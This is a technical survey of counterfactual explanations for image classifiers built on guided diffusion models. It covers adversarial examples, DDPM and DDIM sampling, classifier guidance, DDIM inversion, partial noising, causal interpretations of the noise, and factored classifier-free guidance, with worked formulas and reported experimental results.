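# Counterfactual explanations of image classifiers with guided diffusion models

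## Counterfactual images and diffusion models

A counterfactual explanation of an image classifier is a small, realistic change to an image that changes the label the classifier gives it. If a classifier labels a photograph "horse", a counterfactual for "zebra" might show the same animal in the same field with black and white stripes. Comparing the two images shows what the classifier responds to. Heat maps, the more familiar kind of explanation, mark the pixels that influenced a decision but don't show which properties of those pixels mattered. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko et al., 2026) gives the example of a tumour in an MRI scan, where a counterfactual can help a doctor find out whether the diagnosis was based on the shape, size or texture of a region.

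Counterfactual explanations entered machine learning through law. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed them for automated decisions under European data protection rules, to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time. For image classifiers, the factual image is the real input whose classification needs explaining, the target classifier is the classifier under study, and the target class is the class that the counterfactual should receive.

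The literature on diffusion models uses "counterfactual" in two senses, causal and explanatory. A causal counterfactual shows how an image would have looked if one of its causes had been different and everything else about the case had stayed the same. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's method answers such questions in three steps: infer the hidden circumstances, change the cause, and recompute the outcome. These questions don't involve a classifier. *Diffusion Causal Models for Counterfactual Estimation* (2022) uses the causal sense. An explanatory counterfactual shows what change to the image would alter a particular classifier's answer. In *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues distinguish the two senses and survey only explanatory methods.

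Causal and explanatory counterfactuals can differ. Suppose a pneumonia classifier has learned to rely on a text marker that one hospital prints on its X-rays. The causal counterfactual of a sick patient's X-ray has clear lungs and the same marker, while the explanatory counterfactual may well have the same diseased lungs and no marker. Both are correct answers to different questions, but a doctor who mistook the explanatory counterfactual for the causal one would draw a badly wrong conclusion about the disease. From here on, "counterfactual" means the explanatory kind unless the text says otherwise.

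### Three demands and a loss function

*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko et al., 2022) sets three requirements for a counterfactual image. It must be valid, meaning that the target classifier gives the target class a high probability. It must be close to the factual image, with only the changes needed to change the class, so the animal may change but the background should stay the same. It must also be realistic, meaning as near as possible to a natural image. Other researchers call closeness "proximity" and realism "plausibility". Kirilenko and colleagues also list actionability, which rules out advice that nobody can follow, such as becoming younger. Several groups also want diversity, meaning several different counterfactuals for one image, because more than one change may flip the decision.

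Two measurements recur in this literature. The flip ratio measures validity as the share of inputs for which the method changes the target classifier's prediction as intended. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of features that a standard recognition network extracts from two sets of images. A low FID means that the counterfactuals as a set resemble real photographs. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) warn that such scores are an imperfect proxy for human judgement and that subtle differences in implementation shift them, which makes FID values from different papers hard to compare.

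Written as an optimisation problem, the task is to find the image x′ with the smallest distance D(x′, x) from the factual image x, subject to the classifier f giving the target class y. In practice researchers usually replace the hard condition with a penalty, as in the loss that Oueslati and colleagues give:

L(x′) = λ · L_pred(f(x′), y) + D(x′, x)

L_pred measures how far the classifier's output is from the target class. A common choice is −log p(y | x′), the negative log-probability of that class. The weight λ sets the trade-off between staying close to the original image and changing the classifier's prediction with high confidence. The formula has terms for validity and closeness but none for realism, which makes it unsuitable for images.

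### Adversarial examples and the data manifold

The obvious way to lower this loss is to follow the gradient: work out how the target class's log-probability responds to each pixel value, nudge every value in the helpful direction, and repeat. On an ordinary neural network the result is an adversarial example, an image changed imperceptibly so that the classifier changes its answer. A single step can be enough. The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel value by the same small amount η, up or down according to the sign of the gradient:

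x′ = x + η · sign(∇ log p(y | x))

To a first approximation, the log-probability then rises by η times the sum of the absolute gradients over all pixel values. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 such values, so changes to each value that are too small to see can add up to a large change in the output. The new image is valid and extremely close to the old one, but it explains nothing because a person comparing the two sees no difference or, at most, faint noise.

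Researchers disagree about whether an adversarial example counts as a counterfactual explanation. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that the two are formally equivalent and differ semantically, in what the change means to the person reading it. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, disagrees and argues that they differ formally in their relation to the true label and in how far from the original each is allowed to be. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular algorithms for generating the two coincide, and derive upper bounds on how far apart their solutions can be.

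*Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Väth, Frühwald and colleagues, 2023) counts an image as a counterfactual only if it really belongs to the target class, and as an adversarial example if it merely fools the classifier. Because people can't inspect thousands of images by eye, a committee of other classifiers makes this judgement. But if the target classifier relies on something irrelevant to the class, like the hospital's marker, an accurate explanation will change exactly that and fail the test. The paper acknowledges this and advises against blaming the explanation method for a low score. It seems safer to ask whether a person can see and name the change, and to assess separately whether the new image deserves its new label.

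The usual explanation for why adversarial changes look like noise is geometric. Nearly all possible grids of pixel values look like television static. Realistic images fill only a thin region of pixel space, the data manifold, and a classifier's training examples all lie on or near it, so training does not constrain the classifier's outputs elsewhere. *xGEMs* (2018), an early method for generating explanatory examples, illustrates this in two dimensions, with data that lie on a parabola and two classes separated by a straight line. Steps confined to the parabola follow it until they cross the line, while adversarial steps take a shorter path across the plane and can end up far from any data.

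Experiments mostly support this picture. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) reports that ordinary adversarial examples almost always leave the manifold. On a data set of letters in different fonts, where the true manifold was known, examples confined to it corresponded to visible transformations of the letter. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) tests whether errors on the manifold are hard to find, as they should be if leaving it causes the errors. The experiment used Squiggles, a synthetic data set with a fully differentiable generating process, which made it possible to recompute the true label after each perturbation. Attacks restricted to the manifold had limited success. Requiring realism therefore rules out most adversarial solutions, but a natural-looking image can still fool a classifier.

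A method that wants realistic results needs some model of where the manifold lies. The first ones took it from variational autoencoders (VAEs), which learn to compress images into short codes and reconstruct them, or from generative adversarial networks (GANs), whose generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Either way a network G turns a code z into an image, and the search adjusts the code and leaves the pixels to G:

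z ← z + η · ∇ f(G(z))

Here f is the classifier's score for the target class and the gradient is with respect to z. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) still uses this update. However, *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024) argues that plain gradient steps in the latent space can also stray from the data manifold, because ordinary decoders do not preserve the shape of the data. According to Oueslati and colleagues, diffusion models have become the standard choice because GANs are often unstable to train and VAEs tend to produce blurry images.

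### Adding and removing noise

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. Most counterfactual methods build on the version that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, introduced, usually shortened to DDPM. It begins with a fixed procedure for spoiling images. At each of T steps the procedure shrinks the image slightly and adds Gaussian noise of variance β_t. Because Gaussian noises add up to Gaussian noise, there is no need to go through the steps one at a time. A clean image x_0 reaches step t in a single move:

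x_t = √ᾱ_t x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t) ε, with ε drawn from N(0, I)

The noise ε has one independent standard normal value for every pixel value, and ᾱ_t is the product (1−β_1)(1−β_2)…(1−β_t). One can read ᾱ_t as the share of the original image's variance left at step t. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps and let β_t rise evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02. On that schedule ᾱ_t is about 0.08 at step 500 and about 0.00004 at step 1,000, where practically nothing of the picture survives. (Some papers write α_t for the same quantity.)

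The learned part is the denoiser ε_θ, a neural network that takes a noisy image and the step number and predicts the noise. One round of training runs as follows: take a real image, draw a step t at random, draw noise ε, mix them by the formula above, and adjust the network to reduce the squared error of its prediction. Averaged over images, steps and noise, the loss is

E ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

Ho and colleagues derived an objective that bounds the likelihood of the data, but found that a simplified version of it gave better-looking images.

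A prediction of the noise is also a prediction of the clean image. Solving the mixing formula for x_0 and putting the predicted noise in place of the real one gives the one-step clean estimate:

x̂_0(x_t) = (x_t − √(1−ᾱ_t) ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √ᾱ_t

The estimate x̂_0 takes one use of the denoiser to compute, and its quality depends heavily on t. A network trained on squared error learns to predict an average, so x̂_0 approximates the mean of all the clean images that could have led to x_t. The estimate is sharp at low noise, where these images hardly differ, but blurry at high noise, where they vary widely. The division by √ᾱ_t also amplifies errors at high noise, because it multiplies any error in the predicted noise by √(1−ᾱ_t)/√ᾱ_t, which on the schedule above is about 3.4 at step 500 and above 150 at the last step.

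To generate an image the model therefore goes down gradually, from x_t to x_{t−1}, and makes a fresh prediction each time. In DDPM the reverse step is random:

x_{t−1} = (x_t − β_t ε_θ(x_t, t) / √(1−ᾱ_t)) / √(1−β_t) + σ_t z

The first term removes a little of the predicted noise. The second adds a smaller amount of new noise, with z drawn from N(0, I) at every step except the last, which adds none. Ho and colleagues tried both β_t and a slightly smaller value, β_t(1−ᾱ_{t−1})/(1−ᾱ_t), for the variance σ_t² and got similar results.

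Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, noticed that the training loss depends only on how noisy each x_t is and is indifferent to the path by which the noise arrived. The same trained denoiser therefore serves a whole family of reverse steps:

x_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} x̂_0(x_t) + √(1−ᾱ_{t−1}−σ_t²) ε_θ(x_t, t) + σ_t z

Each step estimates the clean image and then noises it again to the next lower level, partly with the noise just predicted and partly with fresh noise. Setting σ_t² to the smaller of Ho's two values gives back the DDPM step. Setting σ_t to zero removes the chance element, and the result is the deterministic sampler known as DDIM:

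x_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} x̂_0(x_t) + √(1−ᾱ_{t−1}) ε_θ(x_t, t)

DDIM always turns the same starting noise into the same image, so the noise can serve as a code for the image. It can also skip most of the sampling steps, and Song and colleagues report good images 10 to 50 times faster than with DDPM. The speedup matters because DDPM took about 20 hours to generate 50,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels on one graphics card, while a GAN took less than a minute.

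### Classifier guidance

Nothing so far tells the model which class to produce. Classifier guidance adds that information by shifting each denoising step along the gradient of a classifier's log-probability for the target class, and its derivation needs little more than Bayes' rule. For a noisy image x_t and a target class y,

log p(x_t | y) = log p(x_t) + log p(y | x_t) − log p(y)

Take the gradient with respect to x_t. The last term does not depend on the image and drops out:

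∇ log p(x_t | y) = ∇ log p(x_t) + ∇ log p(y | x_t)

The first gradient on the right is the score. It points towards images that are more probable at that noise level, and the denoiser already supplies it, since the score equals −ε_θ(x_t, t)/√(1−ᾱ_t). The second gradient comes from the classifier. Multiplying the whole equation by −√(1−ᾱ_t) turns it back into a statement about noise:

ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, t) − √(1−ᾱ_t) ∇ log p(y | x_t)

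Put ε̂ in place of ε_θ in the DDIM step and the sampler heads for class y. The random sampler needs a slightly different argument, which Dhariwal and Nichol also give. Each random step draws from a Gaussian with some mean μ and covariance Σ. When the steps are small, the classifier's log-probability is close to a straight line near μ, and adding a straight line to the logarithm of a Gaussian leaves its width alone and moves its centre. The new mean is

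μ + s · Σ ∇ log p(y | x_t)

where s = 1 follows from the derivation and larger values are a practical adjustment.

Dhariwal and Nichol found this adjustment necessary when they guided a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without giving the denoiser any class labels. At s = 1, their classifier gave the final images a probability of around 50 per cent for the intended class, but the images did not look like that class. At s = 10, the probability approached 100 per cent, the images looked right, and FID fell from 33.0 to 12.0. The images also became less varied, as recall, which measures how much of the range of real images the model covers, fell from 0.65 to 0.44. Multiplying the gradient by s amounts to raising the classifier's probability to the power s, which favours images to which the classifier assigns the highest probability.

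In a counterfactual method, the denoiser provides realism and the classifier's gradient provides validity. Closeness comes from starting with a noised version of the factual image and, in many methods, from adding the gradient of a distance penalty to the classifier's gradient. Augustin and colleagues also use a denoiser that isn't conditioned on class, so that any features typical of the target class in the result come from the classifier they want to explain.

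*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) raises the concern that adding a classifier's gradient at every step can be read as a gradient-based adversarial attack on that classifier. Dhariwal and Nichol report that raising the gradient scale by an order of magnitude produced no adversarial examples. But they had trained their classifier for this purpose, on images with the same kinds of noise that the sampler produces, so this result does not extend to a classifier that someone else trained for another task.

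The classifier one usually wants to explain was trained only on clean images, but the formula uses its gradient at a noisy image, ∇ log p(y | x_t), and there is no reason to expect that gradient to be sensible. The weighting makes this worse by giving the classifier the most influence on the noisiest images, where it is least reliable. With σ_t² = β_t, a given gradient produces a shift 200 times larger at the noisiest step of Ho's schedule than at the cleanest.

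Väth and colleagues generated counterfactuals for several ImageNet classifiers, first giving the classifier the one-step clean estimate and then giving it the noisy image x_t directly, with the rest of the method unchanged. The flip ratio fell from 0.95 to 0.37 for ConvNeXt and from 0.90 to 0.35 for Swin, both accurate modern networks. It stayed at 0.99 for a classifier that Dhariwal and Nichol had trained on noisy images. For AlexNet, a much older and less accurate network, it fell by only 0.08. Väth and colleagues suggest this may be because AlexNet's low capacity lets it learn only a few features, which happen to survive noise.

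The methods differ mainly in how they handle this mismatch. Diff-SCM, from *Diffusion Causal Models for Counterfactual Estimation*, trains a classifier on noisy images. DiME, introduced in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022), regenerates a clean image at every step and computes the classifier's gradient on that image. DVCE, by Augustin and colleagues, uses only the one-step estimate of the clean image. It also adds a second classifier trained to resist adversarial examples, because an ordinary classifier's gradient still produced barely visible, adversarial-looking changes after denoising.

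## Turning the factual image into noise

A denoiser works on noisy images, so each method first has to add noise to the factual image without losing its content. Diff-SCM runs the deterministic sampler backwards to find the noise from which the model would regenerate that image. This step comes from the causal theory of counterfactuals, where the noise stands for everything about the image that its class does not determine. DiME and DVCE add random noise and stop partway, while much of the image remains.

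### Abduction, action and prediction

Pearl's method works with a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable x as a function of its direct causes pa and a noise term u:

x = f(pa, u)

The noise term u represents all the influences the model leaves out. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (Komanduri, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of causal generative models, describes the three steps for computing a counterfactual. Abduction infers u from the observations. Action sets a cause to its new value and removes its dependence on its own causes. Prediction recomputes the outcome from the new cause and the same u.

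Suppose exam marks follow the rule 50 + 5 × hours of study + u, and a student who studied for four hours got 78. Abduction gives u = 8, which covers talent, sleep, luck and anything else particular to this student. Action changes four hours to five, and prediction gives 50 + 25 + 8 = 83. If u averages zero across the population, an intervention that made everyone study for five hours would give an average mark of 75. This student's counterfactual mark is 8 higher because it keeps the student's own u.

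*Diffusion Causal Models for Counterfactual Estimation* applies the scheme to a model with two variables, in which the class causes the image. Abduction becomes DDIM inversion, which runs the deterministic sampler backwards from the factual image to a noise image x_T that serves as u. Action replaces the factual class with the target class. The class has no causes in this model, so this step removes no causal links. Prediction runs the DDIM sampler forwards from x_T, using the gradient of a noise-aware classifier to steer it towards the target class. Without the inversion, the procedure would be ordinary guided generation as Dhariwal and Nichol described it, and would produce an image of the target class that need not share the factual image's background, pose or lighting.

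### One step of DDIM inversion

With the index moved up by one, the DDIM step is

x_t = √ᾱ_t x̂_0(x_{t+1}) + √(1−ᾱ_t) ε_θ(x_{t+1}, t+1)

Inversion starts with x_t and looks for x_{t+1}. Write e for the predicted noise ε_θ(x_{t+1}, t+1), put in the definition of x̂_0 and solve:

x_{t+1} = √ᾱ_{t+1} (x_t − √(1−ᾱ_t) e) / √ᾱ_t + √(1−ᾱ_{t+1}) e

This equation is exact, but nobody can use it directly, because computing e requires the very image x_{t+1} that it is supposed to deliver. DDIM inversion gets round the problem by using the prediction at the current image, ε_θ(x_t, t), in place of e. The fraction then becomes the one-step clean estimate, and the step is

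x_{t+1} = √ᾱ_{t+1} x̂_0(x_t) + √(1−ᾱ_{t+1}) ε_θ(x_t, t)

Each step splits the current image into an estimate of the clean image and an estimate of the noise, then recombines them at the next higher noise level. The first step starts from the factual image, with ᾱ_0 = 1, and the last step yields x_T.

The algorithms in *Diffusion Causal Models for Counterfactual Estimation* multiply the last term of the inversion step by √ᾱ_{t+1} and that of the sampling step by √ᾱ_{t−1}. This appears to be a misprint. With that coefficient, the first inversion step would add noise at almost full strength to a clean image, and the last would shrink both image and noise, since √ᾱ is only about 0.006 at the end of Ho's schedule. *Modeling Causal Mechanisms with Diffusion Models for Interventional and Counterfactual Queries* (Chao, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2023) uses √(1−ᾱ_{t+1}) for the inversion step, as DDIM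 requires.

Error enters where ε_θ(x_t, t) replaces e. Chao and colleagues describe the replacement as Euler's method, the simplest way to follow a curve numerically: take the curve's direction at the start of each step and treat it as constant until the end. Subtracting the exact equation from the approximate one gives the error that a single step adds to x_{t+1}:

[√(1−ᾱ_{t+1}) − √ᾱ_{t+1} √(1−ᾱ_t) / √ᾱ_t] · [ε_θ(x_t, t) − ε_θ(x_{t+1}, t+1)]

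On Ho's schedule, the first bracket is about 0.005 at step 500. It rises to about 0.10 there if the sampler jumps 20 steps at once to save time. The second bracket also grows, because the noise predictions it compares are for two images that lie further apart. Making 20 times fewer jumps offsets only one of these increases, so the total error should grow roughly in proportion to the jump length. Each step also starts from the slightly wrong result of the previous step.

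*Diffusion Causal Models for Counterfactual Estimation* states in an appendix that faster sampling "does not work well for counterfactuals", but gives no measurements. Its method, Diff-SCM, therefore keeps all 1,000 steps, even though DDIM can skip some. Inversion error is a likely cause of the problem, though skipping steps also gives the classifier fewer chances to steer the image. Keeping every step means running the denoiser 1,000 times to find the noise and another 1,000 times to generate the counterfactual.

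Even a perfect inversion would guarantee only that the sampler returns the factual image when run without guidance. Guidance changes the sampler's path from the first step, so the denoiser then receives images that did not occur during inversion. How much of the factual image survives therefore depends on the guidance scale s as well as on the noise. At s = 0, Diff-SCM reconstructs the factual image, and at high values of s, the classifier's gradient overrides the information preserved in x_T.

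### Partial noising

Partial noising needs no inversion. It applies the mixing formula once, with freshly drawn noise, to take the image to an intermediate step τ, giving x_τ = √ᾱ_τ x + √(1−ᾱ_τ) ε. Guided denoising then runs from step τ down to zero. *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2022) had earlier used this approach for image editing, to turn a crude sketch or collage into a realistic picture. DiME and DVCE use it for counterfactuals.

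The noise ε comes from a random number generator and holds no information about the factual image, so adding it is not abduction in Pearl's sense. Only the term √ᾱ_τ x carries information about the factual image into x_τ, and a second draw of ε leads to a different counterfactual. DDIM inversion, by contrast, always gives the same noise for the same image. Jeanneret and colleagues count the randomness as an advantage, because one image can then have several explanations. They ran DiME five times and measured how much the resulting counterfactuals differed using LPIPS, a distance that compares images by the features of a recognition network. The average was 0.213, compared with 0.044 for DiVE, an earlier method based on a VAE. This variety comes from both the starting noise and DiME's denoising steps, which are also random.

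How much of the picture remains at step τ follows from the schedule. On Ho's, ᾱ_300 ≈ 0.396 and ᾱ_500 ≈ 0.079, and therefore

x_300 ≈ 0.63 x + 0.78 ε

x_500 ≈ 0.28 x + 0.96 ε

By step 300, 30 per cent of the way through the schedule, the noise in any single pixel already outweighs the picture. But the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, so it largely cancels over an area. Averaging over a block of 8 by 8 pixels cuts its standard deviation to an eighth, which is about 0.10 at step 300 and 0.12 at step 500. The same averaging does not reduce the contrast of a broad patch of light or dark, whose coefficient stays at 0.63 at step 300 and 0.28 at step 500. The layout of a face is therefore easy to recover at step 300 and still recoverable at step 500, while the texture of the skin is mostly gone at both.

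The denoiser fills in the missing detail with something typical of its training images, which may not match the original. Jeanneret and colleagues found that DiME's counterfactuals of faces kept the coarse structure almost unchanged, but pendants came out slightly different, and the method failed to reproduce the exact shape of hands, which are rare in portraits. Both DiME and DVCE add distance penalties to the guidance to keep the result closer to the factual image.

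In a control experiment, Jeanneret and colleagues noised images to DiME's usual starting step and denoised them without guidance. The classifier's answer changed in 8.6 per cent of cases. Some of the visible differences between a factual image and its counterfactual may therefore come from the random noise rather than the classifier. The average pixel difference from the original was 0.0492 without guidance and 0.0430 with the full method, which suggests that the distance penalties more than offset the changes needed to flip the label. This comparison is loose because each average covers only the images whose label flipped, and the unguided run had few of those.

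The starting step τ limits how much the image can change. Jeanneret and colleagues trained their denoiser with 500 noise steps, sampled with 200 and normally started at step 60. They compared step 60 with steps 50 and 70 on a small random sample from CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 portraits with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "smiling" and "young". FID+ in the table is FID computed on the same number of successful counterfactuals for each setting, because FID depends on sample size. The last two columns also cover only successful counterfactuals.

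| Starting step (of 200) | Flip ratio | FID+ | Mean pixel difference | Mean probability of target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92.4% | 20.19 | 0.0406 | 0.900 |
| 60 | 97.9% | 20.94 | 0.0430 | 0.924 |
| 70 | 99.7% | 23.21 | 0.0479 | 0.952 |

Going from step 50 to step 60 adds 5.5 percentage points to the flip ratio and worsens FID+ by 0.75. The next ten steps add only 1.8 points and worsen FID+ by 2.27. If DiME's schedule has the same shape as Ho's, the coefficient of the factual image is 0.72 at step 50, 0.63 at step 60 and 0.53 at step 70, so fairly small differences in noise have a clear effect. Step 60 is a sensible compromise for these faces. Changing one kind of animal into another alters shapes as well as textures, and presumably needs a noisier start than adding a smile.

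### Reading the noise as causal background

Treating x_T as the u in Pearl's equation is a claim about how images are generated, and it can be false even if the model reconstructs every image perfectly. *Diffusion Causal Models for Counterfactual Estimation* bases the claim on three assumptions. The first is that the causal graph is known and the effect of the intervention can be worked out from the available data. The second is that the image contains enough information to recover its causes, since otherwise no classifier could learn to predict them. The third is that the training set has labels for every variable in the graph.

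The experiments include only the class and the image as variables, so changing the class also changes everything correlated with it in the data. The paper acknowledges that if a third variable influenced both, the classifier would learn to rely on it and the gradient would change it too. For example, if a hospital prints a marker on its X-rays and treats sicker patients than other hospitals do, guidance towards "healthy" may erase the marker, which a causal counterfactual should keep.

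Diff-SCM's inversion also leaves the factual class in x_T, although the causal model's u is supposed to exclude it. Pearl's abduction infers u from the image and its causes, but Diff-SCM's denoiser never receives the class, so x_T depends on the image alone. Since x_T is enough to regenerate the image, and the image is assumed to reveal its class, x_T must contain the class too. Guidance towards the target class therefore has to work against traces of the factual class in the starting noise.

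Chao and colleagues avoid this by giving the denoiser the causes as an extra input in both directions. They train one diffusion model for each variable in the causal graph and assume that no hidden variable influences two of them at once. Call the inversion g, so that the code is z = g(x, pa), and call the sampler h, so that the reconstruction is h(z, pa). For a variable that is a single number, they prove that z is the true noise u up to a relabelling, meaning z = q(u) for some invertible function q, under three conditions:

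- the code z is statistically independent of the causes pa;
- the true equation f is differentiable and strictly increasing in u;
- the inversion g is differentiable and invertible in x.

The model's reconstruction error bounds the error of its counterfactual. Let γ be the new value of the cause and x* = f(γ, u) the true counterfactual. The code depends only on u, which x* shares with the factual x, so g(x*, γ) = g(x, pa). The model's counterfactual, h(g(x, pa), γ), therefore equals h(g(x*, γ), γ), its reconstruction of x*. If the model reconstructs every value to within τ (here an error, not a starting step), its counterfactual is off by at most τ. Chao and colleagues suggest estimating τ from reconstruction errors over the data set. This is reasonable when the true counterfactual resembles the data, but we can't check the reconstruction of x* itself because x* is unknown.

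The first condition looks the most demanding, but statistical tests on the trained models found no sign that the codes depended on the causes. These models were small networks for simple variables, though, and the theorem does not hold in its current form for images, which consist of many thousands of numbers.

A counterexample by Nasr-Esfahany and Kiciman, which Chao and colleagues discuss, explains why. Suppose the noise has two independent Gaussian components, and in photographs of horses the first sets the pose and the second the lighting. In photographs of zebras, these roles may be the same or reversed. Swapping or rotating two independent Gaussian components leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so both assignments of roles produce the same collections of horse and zebra photographs. But they give different counterfactual zebras for the same horse. If the roles are the same, the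 zebra keeps the horse's pose, and if they are reversed, its pose depends on the horse's lighting. Photographs and labels alone cannot show which assignment is right, no matter how many there are.

To exclude such cases, Chao and colleagues add a condition to the multidimensional version of their theorem. The map from true noise to code may only rotate, reflect and uniformly rescale small changes in the noise, and the rotation or reflection must be the same for every value of the causes. They call this condition "highly restrictive" and hard to verify. For photographs, the theory therefore does not justify reading inverted noise as causal background, though it does identify the extra assumption one would have to defend.

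### Factored classifier-free guidance

Even with a good code, guidance can spoil the parts of the image that ought to stay fixed. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, study this in a method that generates causal counterfactuals and has no target classifier to explain. Their denoiser receives labelled attributes of the image, such as sex, age and whether the person smiles. Abduction inverts the image under its factual attributes c, action changes one of them to give a new list c̃, and prediction denoises under c̃. Because simply switching the attributes often changes too little, the usual practice is to strengthen the effect with classifier-free guidance. During training the denoiser sometimes receives an empty label ∅ in place of the attributes, and at generation time one exaggerates the difference between its two predictions:

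ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅) + ω [ε_θ(x_t, t, c̃) − ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅)]

A weight ω above 1 strengthens every attribute in c̃, including those that nobody changed. In portraits from CelebA-HQ, a higher-quality version of CelebA, changing a man into a woman also produced a broader smile, and adding a smile made one person look older and put glasses on the face. Xia and colleagues call this attribute amplification. Their remedy is to sort the attributes into groups and give each its own weight:

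ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅) + Σ_m ω_m [ε_θ(x_t, t, c̃^(m)) − ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅)]

Here c̃^(m) keeps the attributes of group m and blanks out the rest. Most of the experiments use two groups. One has a high weight and contains the changed attribute and everything it affects, while the other has a low weight and contains the attributes that should stay the same. The denoiser needs no retraining.

To measure amplification, Xia and colleagues trained separate classifiers and recorded how much guidance changed their score for each attribute. The score is the area under the ROC curve, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. When they changed the patient's sex in chest X-rays, ordinary classifier-free guidance shifted the scores for other attributes by 10.7 points and the factored version shifted them by 0.6, while the score for sex itself rose by 7.6. They also changed an attribute, changed it back and compared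 the result with the original image. The discrepancy grew with stronger guidance when they used a single weight, but stayed smaller when they used separate weights.

That test can reveal damage from guidance, but it cannot confirm a causal reading. A model that had learned the wrong rule for horses and zebras would turn a horse into a zebra with the wrong pose, then turn it back into exactly the original horse. Separate weights also depend on a user-supplied causal grouping, and their derivation assumes that the groups are independent given the noisy image. Xia and colleagues treat smiling, sex and age as independent in their portraits, whereas Jeanneret and colleagues found that many of CelebA's labels are correlated.

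## Why denoising returns an edited image to the data

In guided sampling, the classifier's gradient may move the image partly along the data manifold, for example by adding stripes or a smile, and partly off it, by adding adversarial noise. Counterfactual methods rely on the remaining denoising steps to remove the adversarial noise and keep the other changes.

### The score as a pull towards the data

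Written with the one-step clean estimate x̂_0, the score (the gradient of the log-density of noisy images) is

∇ log p(x_t) = (√ᾱ_t x̂_0(x_t) − x_t) / (1−ᾱ_t)

With a perfect denoiser, the score points from the noisy image to the average of the clean images that could have produced it, scaled by √ᾱ_t, the same factor by which noising scales the clean image. The score is the difference between the two divided by the noise variance 1−ᾱ_t, so for the same difference, it is larger when there is less noise.

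Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Model for Manifold Data*, separate this pull into two parts. In the simplest case the data lie in a flat subspace, like a plane in ordinary space. Write Π(x_t) for the point of the subspace nearest to x_t. Then

∇ log p(x_t) = (√ᾱ_t x̂_0(x_t) − Π(x_t)) / (1−ᾱ_t) − (x_t − Π(x_t)) / (1−ᾱ_t)

The first term lies within the subspace and depends on how the data are distributed there. The second points straight back to the subspace, and its magnitude depends only on the distance from the subspace and the noise variance.

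### An example in two dimensions

Suppose that images have only two pixels and the second is always zero. The data then lie on the horizontal axis, and we let their positions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Call the coordinates of a noisy image h and v. The horizontal coordinate h still has variance ᾱ_t + (1−ᾱ_t) = 1, while v is pure noise with variance 1−ᾱ_t. The score is

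(−h, −v/(1−ᾱ_t))

A perfect denoiser predicts the noise (√(1−ᾱ_t) h, v/√(1−ᾱ_t)), which makes the clean estimate (√ᾱ_t h, 0). Putting both into the DDIM step gives

v_{t−1} = √((1−ᾱ_{t−1})/(1−ᾱ_t)) · v_t

h_{t−1} = [√(ᾱ_{t−1} ᾱ_t) + √((1−ᾱ_{t−1})(1−ᾱ_t))] · h_t

When the vertical factors for successive steps are multiplied, the intermediate noise levels cancel, so v shrinks in exact proportion to the noise level √(1−ᾱ_t). For example, a vertical offset of 0.5 at step 300 of Ho's schedule, where the noise level is 0.78, shrinks to 0.5 × 0.10/0.78, or about 0.06, near step 28, where the noise level is 0.10. It reaches zero at the end because ᾱ_0 = 1. The horizontal factor is very close to 1 when the steps are small, and all 300 steps together reduce h by only about 0.1 per cent.

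If guidance pushes the image by (0.3, 0.3) at step 300, about (0.30, 0.04) of the push remains at noise level 0.10, and the finished image has moved by (0.30, 0). Denoising has removed the push to the second pixel, which never varies in real data. If the classifier had a high gradient for that pixel, that part of the push was adversarial.

The random DDPM sampler, which DiME uses, preserves less of the horizontal part. By the same calculation, it removes vertical offsets faster but also shrinks a horizontal push made at step t to √ᾱ_t of its size on average. Of the 0.3 added at step 300, only 0.19 remains in the finished image, and guidance at later steps has to supply the rest.

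Real images vary a great deal in some directions, such as overall brightness, and very little in others. If the data have variance S in some direction, noising an edited image to step t and denoising it with the random sampler keeps, on average, this share of the edit:

ᾱ_t S / (ᾱ_t S + 1 − ᾱ_t)

At ᾱ_t = 0.90, the share is 0.90 for S = 1, 0.08 for S = 0.01 and zero for S = 0. Denoising therefore keeps an edit to the extent that real images differ from one another in the same way.

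Whether an edit along the axis survives denoising also depends on having data everywhere along the axis. Suppose instead that all horses sit at −1 and all zebras at +1, in equal numbers. DDIM with a perfect denoiser and small steps then takes every point left of zero to −1 and every point right of zero to +1. If an edit to a horse stops short of zero, denoising undoes it, and if it crosses zero, the result is a complete zebra. The smallest change that would flip the classifier may give a faintly striped horse, but a model trained without such images will not produce one.

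### Curved manifolds and imperfect denoisers

The manifold of real images is curved. At low noise, Zhang and colleagues obtain the same two-part formula, with the nearest point on the manifold, shrunk by √ᾱ_t, in place of the nearest point on the plane. The formula holds as long as the noisy image is close enough to have a single nearest point, which for a sphere means closer than the radius. On a curved manifold, the two parts interact, so movement towards the manifold also affects movement along it. At high noise, the score is a weighted average of pulls towards many patches of the manifold, and the average clean image need not lie on the manifold, just as the average of the points on a circle lies inside it.

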